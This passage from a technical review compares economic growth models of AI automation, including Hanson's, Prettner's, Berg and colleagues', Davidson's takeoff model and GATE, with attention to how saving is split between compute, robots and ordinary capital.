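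The saving rate does not appear in either formula, and adding a constant rate of depreciation wouldn't change them, whereas in the previous section depreciation could halve the growth rate. Under diminishing returns, saving and depreciation affect how rich the economy is but not how fast it eventually grows. They also affect how savings are divided. Hanson does not report this division, but the equal-returns conditions determine it once the interest rate is set. The first two columns below use the planner's rule with a discount rate of 4 percent and η = 1. The third holds saving at its old level.

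| | Before machine workers | After | After, with saving unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4.3% | 45% | 45% |
| Interest rate | 8% | 49% | 144% |
| Saving (% of output) | 28 | 72 | 28 |
| Computers' share of investment | 7% | 36% | 43% |

Computers' share rises about fivefold or more because they have taken over labour's role in production. It rises most when people save little, because capital then stays scarce, interest rates are high, and the rapid fall in computer prices deters buyers less.

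In the basic model, the switch to computers happens all at once. In a second version, Hanson ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take them over in order, starting with the job where the human advantage is smallest. If that advantage is three times as great in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. This requires computer prices to keep halving every two years and output per person to grow by 22 percent a year.

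Over those four years, the number of computers per person rises about 27-fold, doubling every ten months. Hanson assumes that investors can buy them all at the going price. In *GATE*, doubling the compute stock within a year costs ten times the basic price, so the same expansion would be prohibitively expensive.

Hanson also cites an extrapolation of past growth. Its median prediction was that growth would shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without such a shift.

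### The threshold for robots

Growth in Hanson's model depends on technology getting better. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, shows that growth can continue without any technological progress. The production function is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(L+P)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *P* is now a stock of robots, which Prettner calls automation capital, and each robot does the work of one person. A robot costs the same as a unit of ordinary capital.

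Prettner's model did not require robots and ordinary capital to earn the same return. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, argue that they must, because both are equally good ways of storing wealth, and say that the omission invalidates the model's main results. Suppose that savers always put 30 percent of their investment into robots, α is one third, and both assets depreciate at the same rate. A robot then eventually earns 4.7 times as much, before depreciation, as ordinary capital of the same price, yet savers do not shift their investment toward robots.

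Imposing equal returns fixes this in two lines. Each stock's return is its marginal product, so

$$\frac{\alpha Y}{K} = \frac{(1-\alpha)Y}{L+P} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L+P = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}K$$

and substituting this into the production function gives

$$Y = \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{1-\alpha} K$$

Output is now proportional to *K*, because every new building comes with robots to work in it. The return on saving stops falling, so growth need not slow. Wages also stop rising, because a person cannot earn more than it costs to use a robot for the same job.

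The condition makes sense only if it leaves *P* positive, which requires

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This is the threshold from the first section, with the price of a robot set to one. Below it, robots attract no savings at all. Above it, total capital *W* = *K* + *P* divides so that

$$K = \alpha(W+L), \qquad P = (1-\alpha)W - \alpha L$$

With a constant number of workers, each additional unit of capital past the threshold consists of α ordinary capital and 1 − α robots. If α is one third, the robots' share of net investment jumps from zero to two thirds at the threshold and stays there, while their share of the existing stock rises gradually.

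An economy might never reach the threshold. If it has only ordinary capital, its stock stops growing when saving does no more than replace what wears out. With a constant population, a saving rate *s* and a common depreciation rate δ, the economy gets past the threshold only if

$$s\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{1-\alpha} > \delta$$

Growth without end is harder to achieve, and requires that

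$$s\,\alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha} > \delta$$

With α at one third and a saving rate of 10 percent, the two limits on depreciation are 15.9 and 5.3 percent a year. An economy whose capital wears out at 8 percent a year falls between them, so it would build some robots and then stagnate. Population growth makes the second condition harder to meet for output per person, because some savings must go to equipping the newcomers. Prettner therefore finds that faster population growth lowers long-run economic growth.

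The units are arbitrary, so the threshold is easier to understand in dollars. With the 2019 American figures that Erdil and Besiroglu used and an elasticity of 0.7 for labour, another worker adds about 78,000 dollars a year to output and another dollar of capital adds 8.6 cents. A robot that did one person's entire job and lasted as long as other capital would attract savings at any price below 907,000 dollars. If robots lose 15 percent of their value a year and ordinary capital loses 6.5 percent, the limit is 456,000 dollars. Useful life therefore strongly affects when robots first become worth buying, but it has much less effect on how savings are split once growth is fast.

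Industrial robots cost 100,000 dollars, far below either limit, but they don't absorb most of our savings, because none of them does a person's entire job. Heer and Irmen's calculations suggest the same weakness in the model, which greatly overestimates how much labour's share of American income fell over the preceding 50 years.

### Investment during the transition

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, allow for machines that replace people imperfectly. Their robots include computers and AI software as well as physical machines, so one stock covers both compute and robots. Production has two levels:

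$$Q = n\left[a^{\frac{1}{\sigma_1}}K^{\frac{\sigma_1-1}{\sigma_1}}+(1-a)^{\frac{1}{\sigma_1}}V^{\frac{\sigma_1-1}{\sigma_1}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1-1}}$$

$$V = \left[e^{\frac{1}{\sigma_2}}L^{\frac{\sigma_2-1}{\sigma_2}}+(1-e)^{\frac{1}{\sigma_2}}(bZ)^{\frac{\sigma_2-1}{\sigma_2}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_2-1}}$$

People *L* and robots *Z* together supply labour services *V*, which combine with ordinary capital *K* to produce output *Q*. The productivity of a robot is *b*, and *n*, *a* and *e* are constants. The elasticity σ₂ measures how easily robots replace people, and σ₁ how easily labour services replace ordinary capital. Workers spend everything they earn, so owners of capital do all the saving. These owners look ahead and equalise returns after adjustment costs.

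In the first scenario, σ₁ is 0.5, σ₂ is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive, with nine tenths of the improvement arriving within 15 years. Investors quickly put more money into robots, partly at the expense of other investments. The stock of ordinary capital shrinks by 4 percent in the first five years and does not pass its starting level until year 14. Wages also fall and take 20 years to recover.

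Investment in ordinary capital then picks up, because robots have enlarged the effective workforce and made buildings and conventional machines more productive. In the long run, output and ordinary capital both rise by 71 percent, wages rise by 24 percent, and there are nearly nine times as many robots. Most of the gain comes from the growth in ordinary capital, which investors neglected at first. Without that growth, output would rise by only 21 percent and wages would end up 11 percent lower.

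In the calibration, investment in robots rises from 1.8 percent of output in the old steady state to 9.4 percent in the new one, while investment in ordinary capital is 15.9 percent in both. Robots' share of total investment rises from 10 to 37 percent. Higher total saving funds the whole increase in robot investment, so robots crowd out ordinary capital only temporarily, during the transition.

These shares depend on depreciation. Berg and colleagues assume both stocks lose 5 percent of their value a year, which is very low for a stock that includes computers. If robots lost 30 percent a year instead, with the same starting income shares, their share of investment would rise from 17 to 52 percent. The long-run gains in output and wages would be the same.

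Berg and colleagues study how adjustment costs affect the transition by varying how strongly investment responds to the market price of installed capital. A higher elasticity of this response means that a stock is easier to expand. The figures below come from a second version of the model, in which people keep some tasks that robots cannot do.

| Elasticity of investment | Deepest fall in wages (σ₂ = 2.5) | Years until wages recover | Deepest fall in wages (σ₂ = 5) | Years until wages recover |
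|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 33 | 20.0% | 46 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 27 | 22.8% | 33 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 23 | 27.5% | 28 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 21 | 36.0% | 24 |

When expansion is easy, robots arrive sooner and wages fall further, but ordinary capital also catches up sooner. Slowing investment in general makes the bad period milder but longer.

Wages take much longer to recover when robots are close substitutes for human labour. With σ₂ at 20, a 20 percent rise in robot productivity immediately raises investment in robots from 1.8 to 6.2 percent of output, and wages are still 1 percent below their starting level after 283 years. A forecast that far ahead is not reliable, but the mechanism is plausible. If robots are nearly as good as people, owners keep adding robots for a very long time before human labour becomes scarce again.

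Wages may not recover for all workers. In a third version, robots replace only low-skilled workers, whose wages end up 26 to 56 percent lower, while skilled workers' wages rise by 56 to 157 percent. Adding a sector that robots cannot enter makes little difference, because displaced workers crowd into it.

In the limiting case where robots replace people perfectly, the model becomes a version of Prettner's with adjustment costs and forward-looking savers. Berg and colleagues call the result a singularity because growth never ends. When they raise robot productivity to two thirds above the minimum needed for endless growth, wages fall permanently by 13.4 percent. At these settings, their formula implies long-run growth of only about 1 percent a year, or 2 percent without adjustment costs.

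Reaching 30 percent growth would require robots about 18 times as productive as at that starting level if expansion were free, and more than 400 times as productive with the model's adjustment costs. Those costs were chosen to fit ordinary investment, and applying them to a stock that grows by 30 percent a year is a large extrapolation. Still, in this model, limits on how fast owners can reinvest do more to prevent explosive growth than any shortage of workers.

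### Saving for retirement

Who saves also matters. Berg and colleagues criticise earlier models in which all saving comes from wages. In those models, automation can lower wages and therefore saving, leaving less money for machines, and the economy may even shrink. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, returns to a model of this type, with overlapping generations in which people work and save, decide how many children to have, and live off their savings in retirement.

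Firms use physical capital *K*, hours of work *h* and AI capital *a*:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[h^{\rho}+(\varphi a)^{\rho}\right]^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\rho}}$$

with α = 0.33, ρ = 0.5 and φ the productivity of AI capital. The elasticity of substitution between people and AI is then 2. Physical capital depreciates at a rate $\delta_K$ of 8 percent per period and AI capital at a rate $\delta_a$ of 12 percent. Investment funds divide people's savings so that both assets have the same expected return, including changes in the price of installed capital.

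A small temporary improvement in AI raises the return on AI capital by 0.43 percent and the interest rate by 0.08 percent. Total saving can't respond much at first, so investment in AI displaces investment in physical capital, as in Berg and colleagues' model. Physical capital recovers later. An increase in life expectancy mainly changes total saving rather than how it is divided. People save more for retirement, so the stocks of AI and physical capital both grow and returns fall.

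Yango finds that ageing accounts for 96 percent of the variation in output, but this result assumes disturbances of equal size. The same paper cites an estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, which is a large disturbance. Another problem is that the model applies annual depreciation rates to periods that each last from working age to retirement. A stock that loses 12 percent a year shrinks to 2 percent of its original size over 30 years, but in the model 88 percent of it remains after a whole period.

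The more useful result for the allocation question concerns growth. Yango separates the effect of extra AI capital into a productivity gain and two losses, the crowding-out of consumption and the dilution of capital. With two kinds of capital, dilution has two parts. Ignoring adjustment costs, next period's total capital is output minus consumption plus whatever survives of each stock. Differentiating its growth rate *g* with respect to AI capital gives

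$$\frac{dg}{da} = \frac{1}{K+a}\left[\frac{dY}{da}-\frac{dC}{da}-(g+\delta_K)\frac{dK}{da}-(g+\delta_a)\right]$$

The first term is the productivity gain, since more AI capital means more output. The second is the part of that output that people consume rather than invest. The third is the dilution of physical capital. If more AI leads to more buildings, the economy has to invest *g* + $\delta_K$ every period for each extra dollar of buildings to keep them growing at the old rate. (If AI displaces buildings, the term changes sign, but the loss of buildings also reduces the productivity gain.) The last term is the corresponding investment for AI capital, which is larger because AI capital wears out faster. Growth rises if the first term outweighs the others or, as Yango puts it, if next period's capital responds more strongly to AI than current capital does.

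Both dilution terms get larger as growth accelerates. Suppose people consume 73 percent of any extra output, physical capital stays the same, and AI capital loses 12 percent a year. When the economy grows by 3 percent a year, an extra dollar of AI capital speeds up growth if it adds more than $0.56 a year to output. At 30 percent growth, it has to add more than $1.56.

### How much depends on perfect substitution

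Prettner's robots and the machine workers in Hanson's basic model replace people almost perfectly, and a sceptic could object that the results depend on this assumption. Hanson tests it by reserving some work for people, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. The doubling time then rises from 18 to 27 months, still growth of about 31 percent a year.

The test is lenient, however, because Hanson combines different jobs in a Cobb-Douglas function. This rules out the ceiling on output that arises when human and machine work are poor substitutes.

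Berg and colleagues describe a sharp break between high and perfect substitution: with any finite σ₂, growth in their scenarios eventually stops. But this also depends on how good the robots get. When σ₂ is above 1, robots can supply labour services without any people at all. The model's steady-state conditions then imply that growth never stops if robot productivity rises by more than a factor of

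$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_Z}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma_2-1}}$$

where $\alpha_Z$ is the robots' initial share of the combined income of people and robots, about 6 percent in the calibration. The factor is 16 at an elasticity of 2, about 6 at 2.5, and only 2 at an elasticity of 5. Endless growth therefore doesn't need near-perfect substitution, provided that robots can do some version of every task and become cheap enough. In the version where people keep tasks of their own, growth does stop, at every elasticity that Berg and colleagues consider.

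There is little evidence on the elasticity. Berg and colleagues estimate it at 2.13 by fitting their production function to American data on computing and communications equipment from 1967 to 2013. They also mention a finding that one industrial robot directly eliminates 10.6 jobs, which suggests a much higher elasticity. Yango cites estimates for capital in general that mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7. At those values, growth would still depend on people however much machines improved. Past data may be a poor guide, since the premise is that new machines can do things the old ones couldn't.

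Wages are more sensitive to the assumption. In Berg and colleagues' model, better robots lower wages in the short run if

$$\sigma_2 > \frac{\sigma_1}{\theta_K}$$

where $\theta_K$ is the income share of ordinary capital. Yango derives essentially the same condition, but sets σ₁ to 1, which puts the threshold at 3.03. An elasticity of 2 is then low enough for wages to rise. A 10 percent larger stock of AI capital raises output by 1.4 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, though labour's share of income falls. Berg and colleagues set σ₁ to 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1.43, so the same elasticity of 2 makes wages fall. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about wages mainly because they disagree about how well labour services can stand in for buildings and conventional machines.

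In the longer run, even slightly imperfect substitution helps workers. If growth continues indefinitely with a finite σ₂, wages eventually grow at 1/σ₂ times the growth rate of output. If output grew by 30 percent a year and σ₂ were 2.5, wages would rise by 12 percent a year.

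## Models that set investment shares by assumption

In Prettner's model, as corrected by Heer and Irmen, savers buy a robot only if it earns as much as a building. Nobody can make that comparison with much confidence for an AI training run, because the system it would produce doesn't exist yet. Some modellers therefore assume a path for each kind of spending, usually tied to world output, rather than deriving the split from returns. They then calculate the results.

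Like Erdil and Besiroglu's fixed split, an assumed path of investment shares requires no forecast of returns, so the computer can solve the model one year at a time. This makes it easier to add detail elsewhere, such as separate research on chips and software. But unlike *GATE*, which has a planner, the model can't show whether anyone would want to invest that way.

### Davidson's takeoff model

The most detailed example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson presented in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, to AI that can do all of them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, meaning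 computation adjusted for better algorithms. Their output in one period determines the capital, compute and automation in the next.

Investment in AI follows an assumed path, with faster growth after "wake up", Davidson's term for the moment when governments and technology companies realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. In the simulations, this happens once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. The growth rates below assume continuous compounding, so 75 percent means slightly more than doubling each year.

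| | Level around 2022 | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $20 billion (0.02% of world output) | about 20% | 22% |
| Hardware research | $70 billion (0.08%) | 4–5% | 17% |
| Software research | $10–20 billion (0.01–0.02%) | 20% | 25% |
| Largest training run's share of the world's computation | 0.001–0.01% | about 55% until 2030, then zero | 75% |

(The early rates for chips and for the training share are what Davidson's rough projections for 2030 imply.)

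Chip spending can rise to at most 10 percent of world output, and spending on hardware research to at most 3 percent. The largest training run can use at most 10 percent of the computation available in a year, for example by occupying 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. If chip spending and the largest training run both reached their limits, that run would cost 1 percent of world output.

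Wake-up barely changes the growth of chip spending because Davidson thinks the bottleneck is production, not willingness to pay. The 22 percent growth rate is an average of three loose comparisons: the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 10 or above 40 percent. The takeoff model rules out rapid expansion, a cruder approach than *GATE*'s adjustment cost, which makes it expensive.

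The ceilings are rougher still. About 60 percent of output goes to wages, so an economy in which chips do the thinking might spend a similar share on them. Davidson cuts this to 10 percent to allow for the other costs of running AI and for physical bottlenecks. For the research ceiling, Davidson starts with chip revenues of 30 trillion dollars a year, a figure left over from an earlier ceiling of 30 percent, takes a sixth of that, 5 trillion, and halves it because the whole world spends only about 2 trillion on research. Under the 10 percent ceiling, a sixth of chip revenues would be about 1.7 trillion, or 2 percent of output, before any halving.

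### What happens at a ceiling

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them. After wake-up, four sources of growth close that gap. Chip spending adds 22 percentage points to the annual growth rate of effective training compute, the rising training share adds 75, computation per dollar adds 25 at its recent pace, and better algorithms add 31, for a total of 153 percent. One can use these rates to calculate how much a limit on spending would slow progress.

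| Limit on training | Growth of effective training compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None reached | 153% throughout | 6.0 |
| Training share can rise only tenfold | 153% for 3.1 years, then 78% | 8.9 |
| Spending on a training run cannot rise at all | 56% throughout | 16.4 |

The full model is faster, with a median of 3.6 years, partly because AI itself speeds up the research.

The ceiling on chip spending matters much less. If world output grows by 3 percent a year, chips take about 32 years to go from 0.02 to 10 percent of output, and Davidson notes that the model typically reaches full automation before then. If output grew by 30 percent a year, chip spending that grew by 22 percent would be a falling share of output, so in a fast-growing economy the assumption has to apply to the share rather than the dollar amount.

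Reaching that ceiling would still slow the economy. Take Cobb-Douglas production with an elasticity of α for ordinary capital, which gets a constant share of output, and γ for compute, whose share rises at a rate *v*. As long as the rise lasts, it adds

$$\frac{\gamma v}{1-\alpha-\gamma}$$

to the long-run growth rate. With α at 0.35, γ at 0.1 and *v* at 19 percent, that is 3.5 percentage points, more than the world economy's entire growth today. All of it disappears when the share stops rising.

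### Leaving out profit

Davidson has acknowledged that the lack of profit incentives is a significant weakness. If AI companies cannot capture enough of the value they create, they may be unable to finance training runs above, say, $5 billion, even after everyone has recognized AI's economic potential. The report projects that the largest run of 2030 will cost about $4 billion, so spending would reach such a limit almost immediately, and progress would resemble the last row of the table.

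The model can also err in the other direction, because spending accelerates at wake-up but never jumps. Davidson worries about this too. Hardware progress in the model depends on all research done to date, so faster-growing budgets take more than ten years to have their full effect. A one-time jump in spending would shorten that delay.

The *Takeoff speeds report* contains a good argument for expecting a sudden jump in research spending. Anyone about to spend a trillion dollars on computation for a training run should be willing to pay 500 billion to double the computation each dollar buys. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has brought 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar, so the next doubling of computation per dollar requires cumulative research to grow by only about 14 percent. If cumulative research is 20 times the current annual budget, that growth would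 cost roughly 200 billion dollars. Investors who compared returns would want to spend this immediately, but on the assumed path it takes more than two years.

Actual spending has grown much faster than the assumed path. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while Davidson assumed 22 percent a year for chips even after wake-up. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Davidson's refers to the number of chips and ignores any rise in their price, and AI chips can also take factory capacity from other kinds. But a model in which investment responded to expected profit could at least have produced such a surge.

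If the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute than the default, but the requirement for automating 20 percent of tasks stays the same, wake-up comes about two and a half years *earlier*. This is because the formula that spreads requirements across tasks then lowers them for the easiest tasks.

These problems matter most early on, when the pace of progress in the model largely reflects the pace of investment that Davidson assumed. Davidson finds that AI's own contribution to research becomes significant, relative to rising human investment, only when AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks. For chip production, the threshold is about 45 percent.

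### Feedback loops with constant shares

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use fixed shares for a question better suited to that assumption. They ask when automation makes the growth rate itself keep rising, which is their definition of explosive growth. Under this definition, steady growth of 40 percent a year isn't explosive, even though it passes the 30 percent threshold. Growth that rises from 3 to 4 percent over a century and keeps accelerating is explosive.

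One model has several research sectors connected by two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, advances in one sector help research in another. For instance, better software helps to design chips, and better chips can run more software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

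A stripped-down version with a single research sector shows what saving has to do with this. Let a fixed fraction *u* of all machines *K* work in research and the rest in production, and let the number of people stay constant:

$$Y = A\,[(1-u)K]^{a}L^{1-a}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY-\delta K, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{1-\beta}(uK)^{m}$$

Here *a* is the output elasticity of machines, *m* is their elasticity in research, and θ is a constant. The value of *a* rises as machines take over more tasks. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, research effort has to quadruple each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

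One percent more machines raises output by *a* percent directly. It also raises research effort by *m* percent, which in the long run makes technology, and so output, better by *m*/β percent. Growth keeps accelerating if

$$a + \frac{m}{\beta} > 1$$

because 1 percent more machines then leads to more than 1 percent more output, which at a constant saving share pays for more than 1 percent more machines. Neither *s* nor *u* appears in the condition. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the full model, likewise name the labour share, diminishing returns to research and the shares of tasks automated as what decides the matter, and saving is not on the list.

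If β is 2 and machines start with an elasticity of 0.35 in both production and research, growth becomes explosive only once 49 percent of people's work is automated. If better technology also makes the machines better researchers, which is the simplest form of the technological loop, the second term becomes *m*/(β − *m*) and the threshold falls to 36 percent.

If *m* exceeds β, research can grow explosively without any new machines. The 2023 report calls this a software singularity. When research is fully automated, it requires each doubling of cumulative research to yield more than one doubling of software quality. Davidson gives a central estimate of 1.25 doublings, with a range of 0.8 to 5, and expects the yield to fall as software improves.

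### What saving still changes

If the economy falls short of the condition, the saving share has no effect on long-run growth, as in Hanson's model, but it can have a very large effect on the level of output. Call the left side of the condition *G*. Doubling the saving share eventually multiplies output by

$$2^{\,G/(1-G)}$$

which is 2 when *G* is 0.5 but 16 when *G* is 0.8. An economy just below the line could therefore grow very fast for decades after people started to save more, and someone living in it would have trouble telling this from an explosion.

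Above the line, saving determines how soon the explosion comes. In the earlier example with increasing returns, output became infinite after 20 years. Halving the saving share halves the initial growth rate and delays this to year 40. Davidson and colleagues report a simulation in which fully automating software research, together with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A different saving share would change the timing but, by the logic above, shouldn't change whether the singularity happens.

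The saving share largely determines growth in the borderline case where machines do all the work and technology stands still. Growth then equals the saving share times the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, minus depreciation, as in the first section. Coefficient Giving's *catchup growth technical note* gives the example of machines that produce half their own value in a year. An economy with such machines that saves 27 percent of its output and loses 6.5 percent of its machines each year grows by 7 percent. To grow by more than 30 percent, it would have to save more than 73 percent of its output. Saving can also matter here for the other kind of explosion. If the economy saves too little to replace worn-out machines, the stock shrinks, and research may run out of machines before it has made them productive enough for the stock to recover.

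Nobody expects the saving share to stay exactly constant while output multiplies, but to prevent an explosion in the stripped-down model with *G* at 1.25, it would have to fall by more than 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in output, and keep falling. After a thousandfold rise in output, a share that began at 27 percent would be below 7 percent. By contrast, a forward-looking planner with *GATE*'s defaults would still be saving about 69 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek's review for the point that a falling saving rate would not prevent explosive growth.

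Trammell and Korinek's review is more cautious about research. It concludes that automating production alone would robustly and dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. The two results are compatible if the 5 percent automation outside software is important. Software research alone improves one input, and a little automation elsewhere lets that improvement spread and pay for itself. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks, tasks that hold back the rest, don't overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. That speed depends on investment in AI, a link that a model leaves out when it takes automation as given.

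### When a fixed share is good enough

For any assumed share, one can work out the return it implies. If stock *i* receives a fraction $z_i$ of output each year, its net return in balanced growth under Cobb-Douglas production is

$$r_i = \frac{a_i\,(g+d_i)}{z_i} - d_i$$

with elasticity $a_i$ and depreciation rate $d_i$ as before. If all stocks give about the same answer, the assumed shares amount to return equalisation and nothing much is lost.

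Fixed shares pass this test fairly easily once the transition is finished. In the fully automated economy of the second section, return equalisation moved compute's share of investment only from 44 to 41 percent as growth rose from 3 to 30 percent, so a fixed share of 42 percent would have been close throughout. For short-lived assets, investment also stays close to income. When compute wears out at 30 percent a year and interest is four points above growth, investment in compute is 89 percent of its income at 3 percent growth and 94 percent at 30 percent growth. Davidson's comparison between chip spending and wages, which treats a share of income as a share of investment, is therefore reasonable for chips. It would be less accurate for buildings, where investment is only 70 percent of income at 3 percent growth.

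A fixed share fails the test badly early in the transition. Suppose investment in compute takes 1 percent of output and earns a normal 7 percent, in an economy growing by 3 percent. Automation then raises the elasticity of output with respect to compute from about 0.011 to 0.05. If the investment share stays at 1 percent, as it does in a fixed-share model, compute earns 135 percent a year after depreciation. Equalising returns would raise the share to about 4.5 percent. Output is only about 7 percent lower than it would be with the larger compute stock, so a fixed share can give a tolerable forecast of output even when its forecast of investment is useless. This holds only while compute is just another input. If compute is also used for the training runs that automate the next set of tasks, underinvestment delays that automation and everything that follows from it.

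Models with constant positive shares also leave out the point at which robots become worth buying. If 5 percent of investment always goes to robots, the modeled economy builds them from the first year, even if dividing investment to equalize returns would mean buying none.

An investment share can also reach a limit. Suppose compute has an elasticity of 0.4 and the economy grows by 30 percent, but spending on compute cannot exceed 10 percent of output. Compute then earns 210 percent a year. Equalizing returns at an interest rate of 34 percent would require spending 37.5 percent of output on compute, nearly four times the limit. If the limit exists because factories can't make more chips, buyers bid up the price until chips earn an ordinary return, and the chipmakers keep the difference. Spending then reaches the limit sooner, because at double the price 10 percent of output buys half as many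 chips. If a law sets the limit, the extraordinary return persists, which gives investors a continuing incentive to get around the law.

Even a share well below any such limit must come from other investment or from consumption. If compute took 10 points of the 27 percent of output that the world invests, and total saving didn't rise, ordinary capital would get 17 percent, and its ratio to output would eventually fall by 37 percent. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.35, this would lower output by 22 percent before counting anything the extra compute produced. Whether people would save more to avoid that loss depends on the returns they are offered, which models with fixed shares leave out.

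## GATE: a planner divides output between compute and capital

*GATE* derives investment from the returns it brings. Each year the forward-looking planner from the first section divides the whole world's output among five uses:

$$Y = Lc + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_S$$

Each of the *L* people consumes *c*, and the rest of output pays for ordinary capital ($I_K$), chips ($I_Q$), hardware research ($I_H$) and software research ($I_S$). The planner also splits the available computation between training new AI systems and running existing ones. Because the shares must add up to one, the planner has five independent decisions a year, or 800 over the 160-year plan. A computer finds them by starting from a guess and adjusting it in small steps for as long as discounted utility rises. GATE reports the first 80 years of the plan.

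### How compute becomes labour

Output depends on ordinary capital *K* and a combined labour input *T*:

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

*A* is constant. *T* combines human and machine work on all tasks, using the CES form from the first section with ρ = −0.65. People can work on any task, but digital workers (AI systems that each do one person's work) can do only the tasks that AI has mastered, where they are perfect substitutes for people.

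The largest training run, which *GATE* measures in effective compute, determines which tasks AI can do. By default, it starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at which AI can do 10 percent of tasks. AI can do all tasks at 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations. Running a system for longer can make up for a training shortfall of up to about 300-fold. Even with this substitution, the largest run has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any new tasks. After that, each tenfold increase adds another 15 percent of tasks.

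The number of digital workers on task *i* is

$$N_i = \frac{C_i}{R_i}, \qquad R_i = 10^{15+9i}\,\max\left(1,\ \frac{\text{training that task } i \text{ needs}}{\text{training done so far}}\right)^{2}$$

where $C_i$ is the effective compute that the planner gives to the task each year, $R_i$ is what one digital worker needs, and *i* runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. At the default starting price, a dollar buys chips that perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year. A digital worker then costs a million dollars in chips on the hardest task but only about 32 dollars on a task halfway up the scale. Erdil and Besiroglu, by comparison, assumed 15,000 dollars for every AI worker.

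The last factor in $R_i$ is the penalty for too little training. A system with a tenth of the training that a task needs uses 100 times as much computation to do it. More training therefore lets systems do new tasks and reduces the computation needed for the hardest tasks they can already do, but it leaves less computation for running digital workers this year.

### Why software gains reach every chip

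The two stocks follow similar laws of motion:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = i_K - \delta_K K, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = H\,i_Q - \delta_Q Q$$

*Q* is the compute stock in operations per year, and *H* is hardware efficiency, the operations per year that a dollar of chips provides. The small letters $i_K$ and $i_Q$ stand for what the planner's spending buys, valued at the basic price, after adjustment costs have taken their part. The defaults treat the two stocks very differently:

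| | Ordinary capital | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | 6.5% | 30% |
| Adjustment cost exponent | 2 | 4 |
| Adjustment timescale | 1 year | 2 years |

(The 30 percent is a failure rate for chips in one supercomputer.)

Multiplying the compute stock by software efficiency *S* gives effective compute, *C* = *QS*, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{\dot S}{S}\,C - \delta_Q C + H S\, i_Q$$

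Software growth multiplies the whole stock *C*, while *H* multiplies only new investment. This is because existing chips can run a better algorithm, but a better chip design improves only the chips made with it.

If the planner only replaces chips as they wear out, a 10 percent improvement in software raises effective compute by 10 percent at once. The same improvement in hardware raises it by 2.6 percent in the first year and takes 2.3 years to deliver half its benefit. Reaching that halfway point would take 11 years if chips lasted as long as ordinary capital, so shorter chip lifetimes spread new hardware faster. In an outside review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls the distinction between software and hardware improvements critical and says he knows of no earlier economic model that makes it.

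Research raises both kinds of efficiency. For hardware,

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta_H H^{-\phi_H} I_H^{\lambda_H}$$

and the equation for software has the same form. Growth slows further as either kind approaches a technical limit. Both λs are 0.14 by default, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Hardware research starts at 100 billion dollars a year and a growth rate of 27.5 percent, software research at 5 billion and 70 percent. Another billion dollars a year would therefore add 1.8 percentage points to software growth but only 0.04 points to hardware growth. A planner with more to spend on research would start with software, even before counting its effect on chips already in use.

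How long such gains can continue depends on the ratio λ/φ. For hardware, Epoch AI's documentation for the model gives a ratio of 5.2, but the default values in the *GATE* paper imply 1.8. If research spending rose by 10 percent a year, hardware efficiency could eventually grow by 52 percent a year under the first ratio and 18 percent under the second, ignoring the technical limit.

### The price of expanding quickly

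Let *x* be the amount that the planner adds to a stock in a year, as a fraction of what already exists. Adjustment costs raise the average price, relative to the basic price, to

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

where *a* is the adjustment timescale and χ the exponent. With the defaults for ordinary capital, this simplifies to 1 + *x*/2. For compute, it yields the two multiples in the first section: (3<sup>4</sup> − 1)/8 = 10 for an addition equal to the existing stock, and (1.6<sup>4</sup> − 1)/2.4, or about 2.3, for replacing a year's depreciation.

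| Addition in one year (% of existing stock) | Ordinary capital, average price | Compute, average price | Compute, price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
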